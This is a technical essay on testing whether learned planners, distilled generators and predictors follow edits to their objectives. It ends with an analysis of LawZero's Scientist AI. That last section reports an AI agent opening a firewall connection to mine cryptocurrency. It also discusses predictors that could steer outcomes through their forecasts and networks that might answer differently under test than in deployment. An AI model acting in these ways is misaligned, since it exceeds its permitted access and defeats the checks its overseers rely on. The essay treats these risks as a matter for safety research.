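Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, trained a network to skip the two-prediction calculation of classifier-free guidance. Their "student" receives a noisy image $z_t$, the caption and the guidance weight $w$ as a number. It learns to match the guided prediction of the original generator, the "teacher", by minimizing

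$$\left\lVert \hat x_{\text{student}}(z_t, w) - \bigl[(1+w)\,\hat x_{\text{cond}}(z_t) - w\,\hat x_{\text{uncond}}(z_t)\bigr] \right\rVert^2,$$

where each $\hat x$ is a prediction of the clean image and $w = 0$ means no guidance. Every training example uses a random weight from a fixed range, which was 0 to 4 for a generator of small pictures and 0 to 14 for a larger one. In a second stage, they repeatedly trained the student to cover two denoising steps in one, until it needed very few.

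The table shows the Inception score for the small pictures. This score rises when an image classifier classifies the pictures with high confidence and the pictures cover many classes.

| Weight | Teacher, 1,024 steps | Student, 16 steps | Student, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.8 | 52.5 | 25.5 |
| 0.3 | 74.8 | 79.5 | 37.1 |
| 1 | 139.5 | 139.1 | 75.2 |
| 4 | 224.7 | 204.1 | 157.5 |

Between weights 0 and 4, the 16-step student changes 84% as much as the teacher, and the one-step student changes 73% as much. The one-step student makes a single prediction with no loop, and the weight affects the picture only because the network learned what pictures at each weight look like.

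Picture quality would not show whether a student responds to $w$. Meng and colleagues also trained single-weight students, which have no input for $w$ and so cannot respond to it. At a weight of 1 with 16 steps, one of these students had an FID of 10.3, compared with 10.0 for the student that accepts any weight in the range.

How outputs change can be more revealing than how much they change. In *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Distillation*, Hsiao, Khodadadeh and colleagues (2024) left Stable Diffusion unchanged and trained a separate guide network, which receives the guidance weight and adjusts the generator's internal activity. With the larger of their two guides and 50 steps, FID fell from 43.1 at a weight of 2 to 18.2 at a weight of 8. With ordinary guidance, it rose from 17.5 to 21, so both systems responded to the weight, but in opposite directions by this measure. Different samplers may explain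 part of the gap.

An experimenter can check the calculation at a single denoising step. For a fixed noisy image, the guided prediction changes linearly with $w$, so moving from 4 to 8 should change it exactly twice as much as moving from 2 to 4. A student only approximates this linear relationship, and its training doesn't enforce it above the largest weight used in training.

A negative prompt, which describes what the picture should *not* contain, is another useful edit. In the guidance formula, the prediction for this prompt replaces the uncaptioned one (*Normalized Attention Guidance*, 2025). A student that makes only one prediction cannot use a negative prompt this way. According to *VSF* (2025), distilled models usually run with guidance switched off and use only the positive prompt, but the paper also presents a way to make them avoid a negative prompt by changing the calculation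 inside the network. A response to a negative prompt therefore does not prove that the system uses the guidance formula.

### A reward that the network receives as an input

The same error can occur with agents that learn to act on many different rewards. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the aim of zero-shot reinforcement learning as producing a policy for a newly revealed reward without further planning or learning. Such an agent would follow many reward edits even though it does no search.

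One common design, the forward-backward representation, extends the successor representation described earlier. A network $B$ assigns a list of numbers to each state $s$. When a new reward $r$ arrives, the agent averages $r(s)B(s)$ over recorded states to get a short summary $z$. A second network $F$ then estimates the value of each action $a$ as

$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^{\top} z,$$

and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Unlike a stored table for one old policy, $F$ covers a whole family of policies, one for each $z$.

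*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this design can in theory represent any reward. In practice, however, $z$ has a limited length. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) guarantees an optimal policy only for rewards that are weighted sums of the learned features.

The summary $z$ depends on the reward only through the average of $r(s)B(s)$. With 1,000 states and a summary of 50 numbers, there are at least 950 independent ways to change the reward without changing $z$. The experimenter can search among them for one that changes the best route, and confirm this with an exact solver. A planner that searches with the full reward should then change its route, but the network cannot, because its input is the same.

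### Networks that replace planning

Several systems from 2026 replace the search that LeWorldModel uses for planning. LeWorldModel is a world model that encodes camera images as short lists of numbers and predicts how actions change those numbers. Its usual planner, CEM, tries 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, which takes 45,000 predictions per plan.

In *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026) replaced CEM with a small network called GC-IDM, which takes the current state, the goal and the remaining time and outputs the next action. To train it, they picked two moments from a recorded episode, gave the network both states and the number of steps between them, and used the action recorded at the first moment as the target.

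*LePlanner* is closer to search. It starts with a learned plan and refines it three times. Before each refinement, the world model predicts where the plan leads, and the network receives those predictions and their distances from the goal. This takes 20 predictions instead of 45,000.

The table compares success rates on four simulated tasks and shows how much faster each network completed an episode than CEM did. The CEM column comes from Nguyen and colleagues. The LePlanner figures come from runs in which it, like CEM, carried out a whole plan before replanning.

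| Task | CEM | GC-IDM | Speedup | LePlanner | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room (navigation) | 84.0% | 100% | 38× | 100% | 17× |
| Push-T (pushing a block) | 82.5% | 84.2% | 33× | 88% | 7× |
| Cube (moving a cube) | 67.0% | 98.7% | 2× | 92% | 3× |
| Reacher (moving an arm) | 70.3% | 99.7% | 8× | 100% | 4× |

These times include running the simulator. For the decisions alone, GC-IDM was 100 to 130 times faster than CEM. LePlanner's rates come from only 50 trials per task, so small differences mean little. Its headline 98% on Push-T comes from one of eleven sets of trials. The eleven sets averaged 94.5% when LePlanner replanned after every block of five actions.

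An experimenter who changed the goal image and counted how often each method reached the goal would conclude that GC-IDM follows its objective better than CEM, even though only CEM searches for actions. GC-IDM does well because it was trained on many goals. HILP's policy could accept a reversed direction for a similar reason.

GC-IDM also had an advantage unrelated to search, because it received a new image after every action, while CEM carried out 25 actions between images. *Beyond Action Prediction* (Du, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, using another planner that does not search. This planner alternates between predicting an action and predicting its result, and it reached 82.5% of goals on three tasks. When CEM chose the actions using the same trained networks, success fell to 69.3%. The networks were trained for direct action prediction, which may have put CEM at a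 disadvantage. Still, the result shows that adding a search can make a system worse at reaching its goals.

### Which edits could expose these networks?

Goals outside the training range are the most obvious choice, and Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence that they work. When they trained GC-IDM only on goals one step away and tested it on more distant ones, it succeeded in 34% of Two-Room trials and 35% of Push-T trials. A larger network did no better. CEM, which needs no examples of distant goals, had success rates above 80% with the same world model.

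A stronger edit adds a requirement that a goal image cannot show, such as staying away from the left wall on the way to the goal. An experimenter can add a penalty for being near the wall to CEM's cost function. GC-IDM has no cost function and no input for the penalty, so its outputs would not change.

A conflict edit works for the same reason, as long as the new objective reaches only the loop. LePlanner is a harder case because the distance to the goal is one of the network's inputs. If the experimenter adds the wall penalty to that distance, the network receives an unfamiliar combination of numbers. It might move away from the wall, but its training doesn't ensure that it will.

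Running more search steps can also show that a refinement is learned. *LePlanner* reports that when one version of its controller ran for longer than in training, the predicted cost fell through the fifth refinement and then rose, and the plan never settled. A convergent optimizer would have kept the cost low. This version was trained with an earlier loss, so the final controller may behave differently.

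Even these edits would not distinguish a network that had learned to optimize in general from hand-written code. Suppose a network receives the current answer and the gradient of the energy, and has learned to take an ordinary gradient step of size 0.1. Every edit reaches the network through the gradient, so the network would respond to an unfamiliar objective, a loop-only edit and extra steps just as the hand-written code would.

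A network could also carry out the steps internally. If it received a full description of the energy and each of its ten layers performed one step, its response ratio in the earlier worked example would be 89%, the same as for ten steps of the programmed loop. Sending the new objective only to an outside loop would distinguish this network from the programmed loop, but testing with an unfamiliar objective might not.

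Two procedures with different internal structures can give the same answers, so the outputs alone cannot distinguish them. If a system's outputs follow every edit to the objective, something in the system is probably optimizing the written objective. Finding out whether a programmer wrote that procedure or training produced it requires looking at the code and inside the network.

### When the loop steers but the output barely moves

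A small response has many possible causes besides a network that ignores the objective. Each cause in this table has its own check.

| Cause | What happens | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The optimum did not move | The old answer is still the best one | Solve the edited problem exactly |
| Too few steps | The search stops on its way to the new optimum | Run more steps and see whether the response grows |
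| Poor proposals | No candidate suits the new objective | Rescore the saved candidates, then add random ones |
| Stuck sampler | The search stays in a valley near the old answer | Add random starts or use a better sampler |
| Old value function | Estimates of later reward still favor the old behavior | Remove the value function or lengthen the horizon |
| Exploited scorer | The predicted cost falls, but the real result does not improve | Carry out the plan from every round of the search |
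| Resetting deadline | Each new plan postpones arrival | Carry out a whole plan before replanning |
| Saturated weight | The output is already near its limit | Lower the weight or reverse its sign |

Extra steps help when a search is unfinished, but they make the results worse when the search is exploiting errors in the scorer. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran CEM on a navigation task called Wall and carried out its current plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout. The candidates with the lowest predicted cost include both good plans and plans whose cost the world model underestimates. A longer search finds more of the underestimated plans, much as adjusting an image along adversarial gradients can fail to make it show the intended object.

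Among problems that CEM had already solved, the predicted cost was about as good as a coin toss at distinguishing later plans that failed from those that still worked, so the experimenter has to carry out the plans to tell which ones work.

This also shows how much of the failure comes from the scorer. The counts below follow from Tian and colleagues' results for CEM with 30 rounds.

| World model and task | Problems | Final plan worked | Only an earlier plan worked | No plan worked |
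|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 148 | 58 | 64 | 26 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | 200 | 127 | 25 | 48 |
| LeWorldModel, Two-Room | 200 | 153 | 12 | 35 |

In 71% of the failures on Wall, the search had found a solution and then lost it. The share was 34% on Cube and 26% on Two-Room, so most failures on those two tasks need another explanation.

In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) found planning failures that came from the search rather than the cost. They replaced LeWorldModel's predictions with the real simulator's results, and CEM still failed in 139 of 600 Cube episodes and 87 of 600 Two-Room episodes. In 127 of the Cube failures and 86 of the Two-Room failures, none of the saved candidates reached the goal. When some candidates did reach it, one of them almost always had the lowest cost.

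In cases with any successful candidates, about 93% to 95% of the saved candidates were successful. Such a high share suggests that the search had already narrowed by the time the experimenters saved them. Saving candidates from every round would be safer, since an early round may contain a good plan that is missing from later ones.

Tian and colleagues also found a fix that provides evidence of steering. They trained a small network to recover the sum of the five actions between two consecutive predicted states. They then added a penalty to CEM's cost function for plans whose actions did not match that sum. Success on Wall rose from 39% to 76%, with the world model's weights unchanged. The penalty changed the stated objective, and the output responded strongly. Someone who saw only the original planner's 39% success rate might have doubted that its loop was steering.

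A deadline that keeps moving can also hide a response. *LePlanner* describes an early controller that had trained to reach the goal at the end of a plan of five blocks. When it replanned after every block, the deadline moved back each time, and it succeeded in only 52% of Push-T trials. When it carried out whole plans, it succeeded in 88%. From one replan to the next, the remaining distance $D$ roughly followed

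$$D_{n+1} = 0.579\,D_n + 0.041.$$

This settles at $0.041/(1 - 0.579) \approx 0.097$, apparently too far from the goal to count as a success. Allowing four times as many actions made no difference. That controller was a trained network, but a search planner that scores only the last state of its plan could have the same problem.

Saturation is mostly a measurement problem. Suppose 99% of a generator's samples already have the property that the edit rewards. Raising the weight by 1 lifts the share only to 99.6%, even with a perfect sampler. With 100 samples, the estimated share has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the change would be too small to detect. Lowering the weight by 5 would cut the share to 40%, which is easy to detect.

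A weight can also cancel out before it has any effect. Gao and colleagues' planner, IMWM, standardizes the world model's cost across the candidates by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so multiplying the cost by 10 before this step changes nothing. To change the cost's weight, the experimenter has to edit the multiplier that the planner applies afterwards.

### Mixed systems

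Many systems fit neither description because the network and the loop both affect the output, and how much each matters depends on the edit. In *LeFlow* (Huang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026), one network generates 64 possible paths to the goal and a second turns them into actions. LeWorldModel then predicts where each set of actions leads, and the system picks the set that ends closest to the goal. LeFlow finished its evaluations 4.5 to 14.4 times faster than CEM and had a higher success rate on all four tasks.

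Huang and colleagues found that the selection step raised the system's success rate from 77% to 87.5% on Reacher and from 94% to 96.5% on Push-T. On the other two tasks, the rate was already above 99.5% without selection. The network therefore accounts for most of the system's success on the original objective, but these rates don't measure how the system would respond to a new one.

Two edits to LeFlow's objective could give opposite impressions of whether its outputs follow the objective. If the experimenter changed the goal only in the selection step, the network would still generate paths to the old goal. The loop could pick the candidate that ended nearest the new goal, but probably none would come close. If the experimenter instead added a penalty for fast movement, the 64 candidates might differ enough in speed for the loop to pick a clearly slower path. With independent, normally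 distributed speeds, the slowest of 64 would be about 2.3 standard deviations below the average.

In IMWM, the planner adds the world model's cost to a score from a network trained on demonstrations, and their relative weight varies by task. Before planning starts, an automatic check either gives the world model's cost three times the weight of the learned score, gives it a tenth of that weight, or uses the world model's cost alone. The same edit to the world model's cost could therefore produce very different responses from the same program in two tasks.

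For systems like these, a yes or no is less useful than a set of response ratios for several edits and step counts. The earlier worked example with one number shows why. The original energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-2)^2$, and the edit adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(y+1)^2$, so the exact optimum is

$$y^* = \frac{2 - \lambda}{1 + \lambda}.$$

We consider three systems. The first is the gradient loop, which starts from the old answer of 2 and takes steps of size 0.1. The second is a network that receives $\lambda$ and has learned the correct answers for values from 0 to 2. We assume it treats any value outside that range as the nearest one inside it. The third runs the loop starting from the network's answer.

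| Edit | Steps | Loop alone | Network alone | Network, then loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | 1 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 10 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 1 | 110% | 73% | 103% |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 10 | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| $\lambda = -0.5$ | 1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| $\lambda = -0.5$ | 10 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| $\lambda = -0.5$ | 50 | 92% | 0% | 92% |

If an experimenter tried only $\lambda = 1$ with one step and counted any ratio above 50% as evidence of a loop, the test would miss the loop and mistake the network for one. The negative weight reverses both results, but only after enough steps. It also reveals the loop in the combined system, which looks just like the network when $\lambda = 1$.

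## What could the test show about an inference network designed to have no goals?

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI that is meant to predict events without preferring any of them. Its written objective is a probability model, so an experimenter would edit a prior, a likelihood or a piece of evidence, and Bayes' rule would give the exact response to expect. LawZero has not reported such an experiment, so this use of the test is a proposal.

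### Prediction without preferences

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a system with two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Each theory $\theta$ gets a weight from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(\theta)\,P(D \mid \theta)$$

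The prior $P(\theta)$ is larger for theories $\theta$ with shorter descriptions, and the likelihood $P(D \mid \theta)$ is larger for theories that fit the data $D$ better. Their product, scaled to sum to 1 over all theories, is the posterior. Ideally, an answer averages the predictions of all theories, weighted by their posteriors. If two theories fit equally well and only one predicts that an action is harmful, the average reflects both. There are far too many theories to compute this average exactly, so the inference machine is a network trained to approximate it, which is a form of amortized inference.

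*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this network the Predictor. It receives a statement and some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Another network, the Explainer, can suggest related statements for the Predictor to evaluate and average over. Ordinary code, called the Scaffold, decides whether to release the answer.

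Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, compare the network they aim to build to the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall regardless of who is sitting under the tree. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning, but a classifier trained only to fit observations is not.

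### How goals could still arise

LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term *implicit agency* for goal-directed behavior that no designer specified. Explicit agency comes from visible code, such as a loop that keeps a model acting until a task is done. LawZero traces implicit agency in language models to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate text by people who have goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for acting coherently toward an end. One example in the paper is an AI agent at Alibaba that opened a connection through the firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

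Scientist AI's training is meant to avoid two sources of goals. Its data distinguish "X is true" from "someone wrote X", so the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of continuing it. Training also never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger of such rewards with the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game to make the prediction come true.

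LawZero also argues that dangerous predictors are too rare for training to find by accident. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, illustrates this with the board game Go. If 1 move in 100 is good enough and a win takes 100 such moves, random play succeeds with probability $10^{-200}$. A predictor that steered the world toward a harmful outcome would need similar coordination across many answers. The 2026 paper turns this into a bound:

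$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one network in a trillion were dangerous and training made such networks at most 1,000 times more common, the risk would be at most one in a billion.

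A critic can reply that good Go programs are just as rare among random networks, yet training produces them anyway. One skill produces all their good moves, so multiplying 100 separate probabilities greatly understates how likely such a program is once training favors that skill. LawZero answers that Go programs are rewarded for winning, while nothing in the Predictor's training rewards harm. But a network might learn to plan because planning helps it predict people who plan, and that ability could then affect its other answers. The network would then be optimizing for an objective that nobody wrote, which is the kind of learned optimization discussed at the start.

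Bengio and colleagues accept that such an optimizer could remain in the weights, but argue that it would have to show up in the Explainer's statements or in a rare, coordinated pattern of errors. They acknowledge that neither $R_{\text{shell}}$ nor $C_{\text{bad}}$ can be computed directly in practice, and suggest searching for dangerous networks among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none would not prove it.

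Even a predictor without goals could give dangerous answers. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe a plan that involves building an agent. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor.

### Three edits with the same answer

In the terms used earlier, the energy of a theory is

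$$E(\theta) = -\ln P(\theta) - \ln P(D \mid \theta),$$

and an exact sampler of this energy draws theories from the posterior. Multiplying the prior odds of a hypothesis by 4 lowers the energy of every theory that includes it by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, relative to the rest.

Suppose the van's operator wants to know whether the bridge is closed. The prior odds that it is closed are 1 to 16. A driver then reports a closure. Drivers report one 80% of the time when the bridge is closed and 20% of the time when it is open, so the report multiplies the odds by 4, to 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%. Three edits should each raise this probability to 50%.

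| Edit | Probability of closure after the report | Probability if this driver had reported an open bridge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.5% |
| Prior: multiply the odds by 4 | 50% | 5.9% |
| Likelihood: cut false reports of closure from 20% to 5% | 50% | 1.3% |
| Evidence: add another driver's independent report of closure | 50% | 5.9% |

The last column helps distinguish a full recalculation from a simple adjustment of the old answers. A system that responded to the likelihood edit by multiplying every answer's odds by 4 would correctly give 50%, but it would give 5.9% where the correct answer is 1.3%.

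Related answers should change too. If the van is late 90% of the time when the bridge is closed and 10% of the time when it is open, the probability of a late delivery should rise from 26% to 50% after any of the three edits. The probability of a late delivery *given* a closed bridge should stay at 90%, so it serves as a null check.

The response ratio is easiest to interpret in log-odds. Multiplying the odds by 4 always adds 1.39 to the log-odds, but it changes the probability much less for rare hypotheses. If the odds should have quadrupled and the network's answer moved from 20% to 30%, its response ratio in log-odds would be 39%.

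A new report is part of the question's context, so a well-trained Predictor should respond to it without any explicit loop. The prior and the training data are fixed during training. After that, the Predictor's output depends only on the query, so editing the prior in a file would not change it. The experimenter could describe the new prior in the context, but a response would then show only that the network had learned to use such descriptions, like the objective-conditioned networks described earlier.

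### Why a fixed sampler does not respond

Bengio and colleagues suggest training the network with methods such as generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece, for instance a causal theory one link at a time. Training adjusts its weights until it produces each finished object with probability proportional to a reward. For theories, the reward is the prior times the likelihood, or $\exp(-E)$.

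The training procedure calculates this reward, but the finished network samples without calculating it. Suppose a GFlowNet has learned to produce theories with a closed bridge 20% of the time. If someone then multiplies the prior odds of those theories by 4, the network will still produce them 20% of the time. Its response ratio is 0% even if it learned the old posterior perfectly, so its failure to respond is not evidence of a hidden goal.

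Some GFlowNets can respond to certain edits because they receive part of the objective as an input. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) describes conditional versions with an extra input that selects the reward. *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets* (2023) studies networks that receive a number $\beta$ and learn to sample in proportion to $R^\beta$. Changing $\beta$ only rescales the energy, and these networks have no input for a changed prior.

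An explicit correction step can make a fixed sampler follow the edit. The simplest is to reweight the samples, as in the earlier predictions for samplers. Each theory gets the weight

$$w(\theta) = \exp\bigl(E_{\text{old}}(\theta) - E_{\text{new}}(\theta)\bigr)$$

If 20 of 100 sampled theories have the bridge closed, each of those gets a weight of 4 and the others keep a weight of 1. Each group then has a total weight of 80, so the estimated probability that the bridge is closed is 50%. The unequal weights make this estimate about as noisy as one from 64 equally weighted samples.

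This formula assumes that the network matches the old posterior. If the experimenter can calculate the probability with which the network actually produces each theory, they can divide the new reward by that probability instead. This also corrects the network's training errors, which changes the output even without an edit. The experimenter should therefore apply the same correction under the old prior and use the result as the baseline for measuring the response.

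Reweighting works poorly for rare hypotheses. Suppose a hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.1% and the edit multiplies its odds by 1,000. The correct answer is 50%, but there is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples won't include the hypothesis, and then the reweighted answer is 0%. If the hypothesis appears once, the reweighted answer is 50%, and if it appears twice, 67%.

The other kind of correction takes further sampling steps, such as Metropolis–Hastings steps whose candidates come from the network. After the edit in the bridge example, the sampler always accepts a change from "open" to "closed", but accepts the reverse only a quarter of the time. Averaged over many runs, the result is

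| Correction steps | Share of theories with the bridge closed | Response ratio (in probability) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 32% | 40% |
| 3 | 44% | 78% |
| 10 | 50% | 99% |

The network is the same in every row, so the added steps cause the whole response. A high ratio shows that the correction works and that the network proposes suitable theories, but not whether the network has goals. The experimenter could use the two-by-two design to compare this response with the effect of giving the network a description of the new prior.

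### Edits to Scientist AI's own code

Scientist AI's design already includes some explicit calculations that an experimenter could edit. When the Predictor uses the Explainer, its answer is an average over suggested statements. If the only suggestion is that the bridge is closed, the probability of a late delivery is

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26.$$

If the experimenter replaces the 20% chance of closure with 50% in this calculation, without changing either network or its inputs, the predicted chance of a late delivery should rise to 50%. If the Predictor had instead given a 27% chance of a late delivery with the bridge closed and 26% with it open, the prediction would barely change, because the suggested explanation would have little influence on it. This matters because LawZero expects the explanations to make hidden goals easier to find.

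The Scaffold also has a written rule for withholding answers. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer's release, and withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of harm by a threshold $\alpha$ or more. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 30% chance that answering would lead to harm. If the chance without an answer were 5%, release would raise the log-odds by 2.1. The Scaffold should then withhold the answer at $\alpha = 1$ and release it at $\alpha = 3$.

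This edit tests only the Scaffold's code. Rewriting the definition of harm also tests the Predictor, which receives the definition as text and has to estimate new probabilities. The experimenter could check those estimates in a simulation where the true probabilities are known.

### A null edit that could reveal a preference

LawZero's definition of a goal suggests a more direct check, which is to relabel future outcomes while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor with no preference among the outcomes should give the same answers, apart from the new labels. Bengio and colleagues call this property *consequence-invariance* and prove that the exact posterior has it.

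One illustration is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The Predictor forecasts the chance of a move to the right, and any forecast from 25% to 75% becomes the true chance, so accuracy alone does not determine the forecast. A predictor could steer the marker toward $+5$ and still be correct every time by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of $+5$ and 25% whenever it is to the right.

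Swapping left and right would expose this steering. At $+3$, the predictor gives a 75% chance of moving right. After the swap, it should give a 75% chance of moving left at $-3$, but it gives only 25%. But a predictor that steered toward 0 would pass, because the swap leaves 0 where it is. Bengio and colleagues point out this limitation. They also describe invariance as a specification rather than a practical test, because someone first has to find a suitable symmetry.

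In a simulation, the experimenter can build in several symmetries, including some that map 0 to another value. If the network's outputs violated one of these symmetries, that would still not prove that the network has a goal, since ordinary training errors can also be asymmetric. Errors that consistently favored the same outcome across many versions of the task would be stronger evidence.

### What a full response leaves open

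A system can respond perfectly to every change in the prior odds and still be biased. Suppose the correct odds of some harm are 1 to 5, but a learned likelihood makes them 1 to 50. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 should raise the probability of harm from 17% to 44%, but the biased system raises it from 2% to 7%. Its log-odds change by the right amount, so its response ratio is 100%. The experimenter has to compare its probabilities with known answers to find the error.

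This could happen in Scientist AI because Bengio and colleagues expect to use the inference machine to estimate some likelihoods. A preference in that network could then become part of the energy, and a correction step based on that energy would preserve it. Someone could also choose the prior or the data so that even the exact posterior led to harmful decisions, which the 2026 paper's argument does not cover.

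The network may also omit good theories. The 2025 paper compares finding theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, where a searcher who has not visited every place cannot be sure of having found every peak. As a partial remedy, it proposes giving the system all existing scientific theories. An experimenter can also add a missing theory by hand, calculate its prior and likelihood, and see how much the answer changes, but only if someone has thought of that theory.

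Finally, the Predictor may behave differently on questions the experimenter did not ask. A network that gave biased answers to one question in 100,000 would have a 99% chance of showing no bias on 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it should answer an identical question the same way during testing and in use. But test questions often differ from real ones in wording or context, and a network could respond to those differences. Experimenters could reduce this risk by testing with the exact harm questions the Scaffold asks in normal operation.
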